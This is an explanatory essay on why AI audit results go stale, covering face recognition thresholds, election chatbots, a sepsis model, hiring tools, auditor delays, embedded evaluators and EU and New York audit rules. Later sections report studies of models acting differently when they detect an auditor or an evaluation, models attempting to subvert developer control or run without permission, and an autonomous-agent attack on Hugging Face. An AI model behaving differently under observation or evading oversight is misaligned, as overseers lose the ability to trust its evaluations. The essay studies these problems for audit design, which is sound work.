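In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to search for every member of Congress among 25,000 arrest photographs. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that nearly 40% of the 28 false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Congress has 535 members, so Rekognition falsely matched roughly 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others.

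Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the customer chooses the score at which a pair counts as a match. The ACLU left this threshold at the default of 80%. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Amazon replied that 80% was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that it advised police to use at least 95%. The same day, it raised its recommendation to 99%. Amazon also searched for members of Congress among more than 850,000 faces at the 99% threshold and reported no false matches.

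The ACLU answered that Rekognition had never prompted it to state the purpose of the search, and that Amazon's website showed an 80% threshold for verifying employees' faces. *About-Face*, a timeline from the Project On Government Oversight, adds that an earlier Amazon blog post used an 85% threshold in an example about identifying persons of interest to the police.

Gizmodo then asked the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police force that Amazon had acknowledged as a client. The office's spokesperson said, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold."

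| Setting | Threshold | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU's test | 80 | Every face that scores 80 or more |
| Amazon's advice to police | 99 | Only very close matches |
| Washington County | None | The five closest faces, however low they score |

Amazon was right that the ACLU's count didn't apply at a threshold of 99%. But Amazon's own result applied even less to Washington County, where a search for someone missing from the database would still return five faces, all of them wrong. The county had a reason to accept this, since one of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. Its investigators treated the faces as leads and could not take enforcement action on a lead alone. Neither test measured how often they pursued the wrong person, which is the figure that matters most there.

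The size of the database matters as well. A service card that AWS published for the October 2024 version reports a laboratory test at a threshold of 95. In the worst of six demographic groups, the software wrongly matched about 0.00012% of pairs of different people. If that rate applied to a search as large as the ACLU's, the number of false matches would be:

535 × 25,000 × 0.0000012 ≈ 16

The laboratory used clear, well-lit photographs, so a search of blurry images could be less accurate. AWS tells customers to test the software on their own content for each use, and it has a moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations.

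A hiring tool that returns scores has the same problem. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and average 62 for White applicants and 60 for equally qualified Black applicants. Two employers use the tool with different cutoffs:

| Cutoff | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Disparity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57.9% | 50.0% | 7.9 points | 0.86 |
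| 75 | 9.7% | 6.7% | 3.0 points | 0.69 |

The stricter employer has the smaller disparity in points but fails the four-fifths rule, which the other employer passes. An auditor who keeps the scores as well as the yes-or-no decisions can calculate the result for any cutoff without running the test again.

### Election answers through the API and the app

In January 2024 more than 40 election officials and AI experts tested five models on 26 questions that voters might ask. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that 51% of the 130 answers were each judged inaccurate by most of the raters on a team. None of the models correctly explained that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. GPT-4 did best, but about a fifth of its answers were inaccurate.

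The testers had queried the models through their APIs. A Meta spokesperson said this made the analysis "meaningless", because Llama 2 was a model for developers, while the public would use the company's Meta AI chatbot. When Meta asked Meta AI the same questions, most answers directed users to official sources. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic was about to add a pop-up that sent voters to a nonpartisan website, but only in its own chatbot.

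Angwin and colleagues had listed their use of APIs as a limitation. They argued that it was still justified because other companies build apps on these APIs, so voters may use the models without knowing it. Llama 2, for example, ran in public chatbots from Perplexity Labs and Poe.

Proof News' follow-up a month after publication, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, put six of the questions to four companies' free chatbots. Meta AI always linked to a government website, and Gemini always suggested a Google search. These answers told voters little, but they weren't wrong. ChatGPT and Claude now answered the question about the hat correctly, but neither ever sent users to the voting website its company had promised, and Claude invented a link for voters in Nevada.

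This supports Meta's and Google's position on their own apps. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT and Claude, because more than the interface had changed. The January test used GPT-4, while the free ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5. The Claude chatbot ran Claude 3, which Anthropic had not yet released in January. The companies had also seen the questions before the chatbot test. To isolate the effect of the interface, an auditor would need to send new questions to the same model by both routes on the same day.

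Google made the same defence after a later test, covered in Proof News' *AI Models Provide Inaccurate Information to Voters with Disabilities*, saying that its API "is meant for developers". That is a good reason not to apply the result to Gemini's own app, but the result still matters to a voter who uses an app built by one of those developers. The hiring tool's vendor is one of these developers, so for its applicants an API test is closer to real use than a chatbot test. A company's own app can also get worse while its API doesn't, as happened with Anthropic's programming assistant in spring 2026.

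### The Epic sepsis model at different hospitals

Even a test of the real product with its real settings covers only one site. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on patients from outside the data used to build it. The test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

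At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis:

- share of sepsis cases caught: 843 / 2,552 ≈ 33%
- share of alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%

Of the 843 sepsis patients Epic's model flagged, doctors had already recognised many, and only 183 hadn't received antibiotics in time. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

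Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before it starts using the model. But Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and a different one would not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients. Epic's objection is stronger if tuning includes retraining the model on local patients.

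The two sets of figures were also based on different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers had relied partly on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment, while Wong and colleagues used criteria from US health agencies. Some of the gap may therefore come from how sepsis was defined rather than from differences between hospitals.

Later evidence suggests that the model's performance also depends a good deal on the hospital. In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested it at nine hospitals in a single network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. By then Epic had overhauled the model and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. Local training may well improve the predictions, but it also gives each hospital different weights, so an audit at one hospital no longer tests the same model that another hospital uses.

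Even if a model had the same error rates at every hospital, the share of its alerts that were correct would depend on how common sepsis was there. Michigan's model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis. At a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, 10,000 stays would include 200 cases. The model would catch 66 of them and raise 1,666 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts would be correct. The theory of transportability allows this kind of adjustment when only the population differs.

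### Facebook's feed during an emergency

The chronological-feed experiment that Munger called "already historical" led to a dispute about the months in which it ran. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran it on Facebook for three months around the 2020 US election, comparing users given a chronological feed with users who kept the usual algorithm. They detected no significant effect on political polarisation, but reported that the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources. Readers could easily conclude from this that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

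In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These reduced the misinformation shown to the comparison group. Some invented figures show why that matters:

| | Ordinary month | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy posts, chronological feed | 4% | 4% |
| Untrustworthy posts, Facebook's algorithm | 3% | 2% |
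| Difference | 1 point | 2 points |

The algorithm's measured benefit doubles, although the chronological feed hasn't changed. With larger emergency changes, an algorithm that usually shows more misinformation than the chronological feed could appear to show less.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had already cautioned in the paper that a different period or algorithm might give different results. That is a fair defence of the paper, since random assignment made the comparison sound for those months, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion about how the algorithm normally behaves. Testing more users in the same months wouldn't have helped, because Facebook had applied the emergency measures to the whole comparison group. The researchers would have needed a dated list of the changes from the company, or a second experiment in a quieter year.

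### The audit as a deployment of its own

A test has its own users and conditions, which may affect the model's answers. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published in August 2026 by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, examined how models respond to different users. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities: 70 prominent people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. They presented each identity mainly by placing a name, an occupation and an email address in the context of Anthropic's programming assistant.

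The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated its confidence that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline requests. When the user was a prominent person in AI, Claude's confidence in its own actions was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its grades, out of 10, were 0.11 points lower.

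Some individuals had larger effects than the averages. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her on 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant on 16. They had picked her because her effect was among the largest, so the effects for other auditors should be smaller.

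A paired hiring test has some protection against a model that behaves differently for auditors. Both applications in a pair come from the same account, so if the model becomes equally strict with both, much of the effect cancels out. It won't cancel out if the model shows less racial bias when it detects an auditor. A test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests lacks this protection because it measures an absolute rate.

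Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. That figure alone can't establish that the model behaved better in the evaluation than it would in ordinary use.

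OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in production, and all six did worse in the tests. The tests were long tasks in which the models met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted it substantially in the other.

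A wrong guess about the test's purpose could explain the gap. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that would stop it in ordinary work. The largest gaps were in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. An auditor therefore needs to know what a model thinks is being tested, as well as whether it suspects a test. Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for finding this out. In the Transluce study, the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible evaluation in fewer than 3% of their reasoning traces, though their answers still shifted.

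Auditors disagree about the remedy. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues for sampling a model's behavior when it has no sign of being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, and the methods can be combined. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests alongside deployment monitoring and adversarial audits.

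In an older hiring audit, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers who didn't know about the experiment. An auditor could similarly mix invented applications into a hiring tool's ordinary traffic, a few at a time, with varied formatting and through the usual account. This would take longer than sending 1,000 pairs of applications in an afternoon, but the results would better reflect how the tool treats real applicants.

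### Systems that learn while people use them

In all these cases, an auditor could at least return to the same setting and find the same weights. With continual learning, the auditor could no longer rely on this, because the model's weights would keep changing in response to its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* said in January 2026 that the leading models did not yet use continual learning at scale.

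Suppose two employers install the same hiring tool with a disparity of 1 percentage point, and the tool learns from recruiters' decisions. Recruiters at the first firm favour White applicants by 9 points, while those at the second treat both groups alike. If each week of learning closes 5% of the gap between the tool's disparity and the recruiters', then after 26 weeks the disparities are:

- first employer: 9 − (8 × 0.95²⁶) ≈ 6.9 points
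- second employer: 1 × 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.3 points

Neither employer has installed an update, and both could truthfully say they use the tool the auditor tested in January. But an audit of one employer would now be badly misleading about the other.

Safety can drift in a similar way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a programming assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so a system that learns from user satisfaction may gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. Refusals and abilities depend on the same weights, and nothing prevents the learning from changing the weights that matter for safety.

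The system may learn from repeated tests. If the auditor's 1,000 pairs enter the tool's learning stream every month, the tool could learn to treat those pairs fairly while staying biased on real applications. The auditor could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but the copy would start to go out of date as soon as the original learned from its next applicant.

Saved memory already causes a milder version of the problem. An assistant that stores notes about its users and adds them to later requests can treat two customers differently even though its weights are fixed. But an auditor can read those notes, and an employer can delete one that causes trouble. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful lesson from a model's weights, so it would be safer to restore an earlier copy, which would also discard everything useful the tool had learned since.

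## Slow audit research and fast releases

Buolamwini and Gebru ran the *Gender Shades* tests in May 2017 and published them nine months later, by which time IBM had a new version. Companies now release language models much faster than that. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* give dates for assessments by two groups that test leading models for dangerous behaviour. Four of these assessments appeared on the day OpenAI released the model in question: GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The average gap between those releases was:

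(104 + 22 + 56) / 3 ≈ 61 days

OpenAI released other models in between, so the true gap was shorter. Google's `gemini-3.7-flash` lasted 56 days before Google sent its users to a successor. The newest model in the studies Iacono reviewed was typically 281 days old at publication. At one release every 61 days, readers would be four or five models behind.

Models stay in service long after newer ones come out. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and plans to shut it down in January 2027, 21 months later. A study that takes a year can still describe the model behind an employer's tool if the employer has pinned the tool to a snapshot. If the employer uses an alias, the model may have changed several times by then.

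The delay between testing and publication varies a great deal:

| Audit or study | Testing or period covered | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | May 2017 | February 2018 | 9 months |
| *Actionable Auditing* | August 2018 | January 2019 | 5 months |
| Epic sepsis model at Michigan | December 2018 to October 2019 | June 2021 | 20 months |
| Facebook's chronological feed | Late 2020 | 2023 | Over 2 years |

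These are individual cases with known dates, so they don't give an average for the field.

For language models, Stephen Turner's blog post on Queen and Zou's study has a useful example. The article comparing doctoral students with GPT-4o appeared in the journal PLOS One in April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the first query can't have been earlier than that. The journal received the manuscript in December 2025, and Turner thinks the researchers probably did much of the work in 2024 or 2025. If they collected the model's answers in January 2025, the timeline was:

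11 months before submission + 4 months at the journal = 15 months

Turner recommends posting results as a preprint before peer review, or skipping peer review if the results would be out of date by the first request for revisions. On these assumptions, a preprint would have saved four of the 15 months, since the other 11 passed before the paper was submitted.

### Where the time goes

Auditors often have to wait for access to a model. METR's delays depended heavily on when it could start:

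| Model | Public release | METR's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 44 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |

OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Early access can remove a delay without weakening the audit, because waiting for access doesn't make findings more accurate. But an early version may differ from the one customers get. Apollo Research tested what it called a near-final checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) of GPT-5.3-Codex. Apollo considered it representative of the released model, but that claim of sameness also needs evidence.

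Early access also doesn't guarantee a result. Apollo had a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment of it.

Designing an audit with the people it concerns takes time, but it makes the finding more reliable. People from the groups in Facchini's audit could have checked the founders' names, which came from GPT-4o, and might have suggested harms that Facchini hadn't thought of measuring.

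Careful labelling matters for the same reason. Llama Guard classified the one-letter answer "C" as dangerous, an error that a person reading a sample of the answers would probably have noticed. An auditor can save time by having people check only a sample, but skipping human checks altogether risks publishing a wrong number.

Ethics review mainly protects people, so a university committee has little to examine when an auditor sends invented résumés straight to a model. It has more to consider if the auditor wants real applicants' records, or plans to mix invented applications with the real ones an employer receives, which would take up recruiters' time without their consent.

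Giving the company a chance to respond can improve an audit. After comments from Anthropic, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made small changes to METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, including some to the methodology. Their conclusions stayed the same. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't redact anything.

A right to approve publication is harder to justify. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased versions as confidential. If an assessor found a fault in an early version that OpenAI never released, the public might not hear about it.

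Companies also want time to fix problems before findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a delay. This is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it, but much less so for a racial disparity in hiring. Withholding that finding doesn't protect applicants, because the tool keeps rejecting them while the company works on the repair. By publication, the finding may also describe a version that no longer exists, and the company can then dismiss it as old.

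Peer review can catch errors in a finding too, but it can happen after publication. Narayanan and Kapoor found the flaw in the prime-number test by reading a public preprint, and Chen and colleagues then corrected it. The first version misled readers for a while, so auditors who publish early should at least release their questions and raw answers to help others find such mistakes.

### Whether audits should be faster

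Turner argues that academic publishing takes too long to support general claims about language models. Automated tests could save more time than preprints because they also shorten the work before submission. Once an auditor has written 1,000 pairs of applications, repeating the test takes an afternoon. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also emphasises repeatable tests, along with the evaluators' expertise.

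Others in the field doubt that the most important evidence is so easy to collect. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing, because auditors mainly need access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, similarly says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing".

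Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a different worry about quick tests, which is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Running such a benchmark every day would keep the scores current, but they might still be very weak evidence about this risk.

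Some harms also depend little on which version of a system is in use. A new version of Rekognition, for instance, wouldn't have changed the Washington County sheriff's office's practice of using it without a confidence threshold. An auditor would have had to ask the office to learn about that practice. Legal claims can also outlast a version, since replacing a hiring tool's model in June doesn't undo an unlawful rejection in January.

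Both sides are right, but about different uses of an audit. An employer deciding whether to keep using a tool in December needs a recent test, even a fairly crude one. A court deciding what happened in January needs an accurate test of the January version, and can wait a year for it. Replacing the slow test with the quick one to save money would be a mistake.

### Making companies wait

Companies could slow down instead of speeding up the auditors. Krywko reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Anthropic has since delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027, according to a news summary alongside EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. It has also introduced a 14-day wait before anyone inside the company can use a newly trained leading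 model for research.

OpenAI has also put its largest planned run of one type of training on hold, but says it hasn't paused all training or customer products. So these delays may give safety researchers more time without helping the employer much. Google, for example, could hold back its next large model for a year and still switch an existing model name to a different model overnight.

A stricter rule would stop a company from replacing any audited model until someone had audited the new one. The main objection is that updates also fix problems. Microsoft's new software nearly closed the gap that *Gender Shades* had found. If such a rule had applied and the audit had taken nine months, Microsoft's customers would have used the worse version for those nine months.

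A short wait with a fixed test would avoid most of this cost. Fourteen days is too short for any of the studies in the first table above, but long enough to test 1,000 pairs of applications. If the update passed, the company could release it while slower research continued. Cotra's worry still applies to risks that nobody knows how to test for, since waiting two weeks for a meaningless score wouldn't make anyone safer.

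### Access to retired models

A slow audit becomes much harder if the company withdraws the model halfway through. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early model for writing code. Researchers objected that nobody could then reproduce published work that relied on it, and OpenAI offered them continued access through a research programme.

Policies have improved since then, but mostly on storing old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later tests possible in principle, but it doesn't give outside auditors the right to run them, and running an old model takes up chips that the company could use for a current one.

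Repeating an audit takes more than the model's saved weights. To repeat a July 2026 test of Claude Fable 5, an auditor would also need that month's filters and default settings and, if the test was of a hiring tool built on the model, the vendor's system prompt. Companies could support audits of old systems by saving all of this together and making each retired model available for a week every year. Until they do, auditors can save every question and answer so that others can at least recheck the analysis.

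### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay also proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. These evaluators wouldn't have to wait for a release or guess what the company had changed from a model's answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" the same day.

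Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a test just before release can come too late. AI companies use new models internally long before selling them, and a model could do harm during that period. Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which happened much earlier in development than outsiders would normally have tested. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an auditor can't learn by querying an API.

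Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce an arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and METR accepts no payment for its assessments.

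METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic had relied on the company's own reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a February report on the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and had overly coarse questions. This criticism still applies when Anthropic releases a new model, because the survey's flaws don't depend on what the model can do.

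On 5 November METR published two reports from an assessment for which Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is much less useful 16 weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the company in October, so its findings were at most about five weeks old when published.

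Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But outsiders can't check the reasoning as Narayanan and Kapoor checked the test of prime numbers, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers mostly have to trust METR's judgment.

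Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards also doubt that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Amodei has said that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

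METR has also tried assessing companies instead of individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human permission. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whatever models the companies release in the meantime. This approach suits questions about monitoring and security, since the same safeguards may cover several models. It can't replace testing a hiring tool, where an audit may need to detect differences between models.

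### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these plans, METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire would study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

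Transluce's terms are the clearest about the limits. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

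Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about that model. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the internal model has a serious problem, the committee could hear about it early, while the public would learn only about models already on sale. The pilot therefore removes little of the delay for the public.

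Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI wrote on X that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

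The arrangement with Apollo soon led to a public dispute. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also said the company was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports both statements.

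Chen's reply allows for wider access later, so the two accounts may be partly consistent. But in its announcement, OpenAI promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" even in the first stage. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo is getting less than that.

The difference matters because of what Apollo is supposed to find out. It has four claims to assess:

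1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not lead them to attempt it.
3. They have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Evidence from one part of one model's training could support part of the first claim for that model. It would be of almost no use in assessing the third, which depends on what models did after training. Nightingale's researchers similarly concluded that the access was insufficient for assessing the claims.

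Apollo has at least kept the right to explain such limits publicly. Apollo Research had already warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or companies ignored their findings. Even with full access, the model Apollo studied could have two successors by the time it publishes, because four months is about twice the average gap between the OpenAI releases at the start of this section.

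## Rules for when an audit must be repeated

Someone has to decide how long an audit's result will count. A regulator can set a calendar date on which every audit expires, require a new audit after a certain kind of change to the system (an event trigger), or approve some changes in advance so that the company can make them without repeating the audit. Existing laws use all of these designs, sometimes in combination, although most of them have little to do with bias in hiring.

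### One year in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, and its public guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still includes the one-year limit.

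An audit from 12 January 2026 therefore covers the employer until 12 January 2027. The employer can budget for that date. An inspector can check it by reading one line of the audit summary, and nobody has to judge whether an update was important.

The law has no rule about updates. If the vendor changes the model once, at a random point in the year, the employer will on average rely on the old result for another six months. The law could reasonably be read to forbid this already, since it requires an audit of the tool in use, and a tool with a new model may not be the one the auditor tested. But the employer could reply that the vendor, product name and purpose are the same, and the law doesn't define when one tool becomes another.

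A fixed schedule can also require an audit too early. An employer that runs an unchanged model on its own machines still needs a new audit every year. That audit has some value, because the employer's applicants may have changed, but the money might do more good if spent auditing a tool that changed three times that year.

A clear deadline for repeating an audit has little effect if nobody enforces it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency has since become more active. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under the agency's new commissioner,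 Sam Levine, but this is a forecast about the agency's work in general.

### Large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each company must pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. Under Article 34, it must also assess the risks of its service every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

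The European Commission used the second part of Article 34 against TikTok in April 2024. TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission suspected that the company hadn't assessed the risks first. TikTok withdrew the rewards, and in August the Commission made the withdrawal binding. If Article 34 had set only a yearly deadline, the Commission would have had a much weaker case for acting so soon after the launch. But the launch only required TikTok to do its own assessment, and the independent audit still took place once a year.

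### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the main trigger for a repeat audit is a change to the system. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment when a system that has already passed undergoes a "substantial modification".

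Article 3(23) of the Act defines that term. A change is a substantial modification if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it and it does at least one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it alters the purpose for which the company had the system assessed.

Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" of the hiring system, even though Google provides the model inside it. The vendor would normally carry out the tool's conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. So even when a change triggers a new assessment as intended, the result is normally another self-assessment rather than an independent audit, though authorities can inspect it later.

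None of this binds the hiring vendor yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

The same regulation is lenient toward older systems. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the tool's design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) According to a recital in the original Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The vendor of an older tool therefore has to do a first assessment only if a change counts as significant,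 which gives it a strong reason to describe a new model as routine maintenance.

### Where the line falls for a hiring tool

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tests the definition of a substantial modification on a retailer's tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The paper is part of a series that CERRE, a Brussels think tank, produced with support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In the example, the retailer starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds an analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks those changes would probably meet the definition if the first assessment hadn't covered them, but four smaller changes are harder to classify.

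| Change | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | The purpose is similar, but the tool affects more people |
| The retailer retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
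| The vendor switches to a newer language model | Accuracy changes significantly, but the vendor may have planned for upgrades |

Changing the cutoff can reverse an audit finding, although it looks like the most harmless of the changes because the retailer only uses a setting that the vendor supplied. With the same model and applicants, the invented hiring scores discussed earlier passed the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 60 and failed it at 75.

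Whether the new language model requires another assessment depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its first one. A vendor that mentioned future upgrades could argue that it had foreseen this one. Schnurr points out that companies can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

A statement that the model may change shouldn't be enough to excuse an upgrade whose effects on applicants nobody has examined. In January, the vendor can't test a model that Google will release in June, but it could commit to a test that any later model must pass.

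A new assessment needn't repeat everything. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites, lets a company reuse its existing tests and documents for any aspect that the modification doesn't affect. If the vendor changes the model, it might keep its instructions for recruiters but would have to measure accuracy and bias again.

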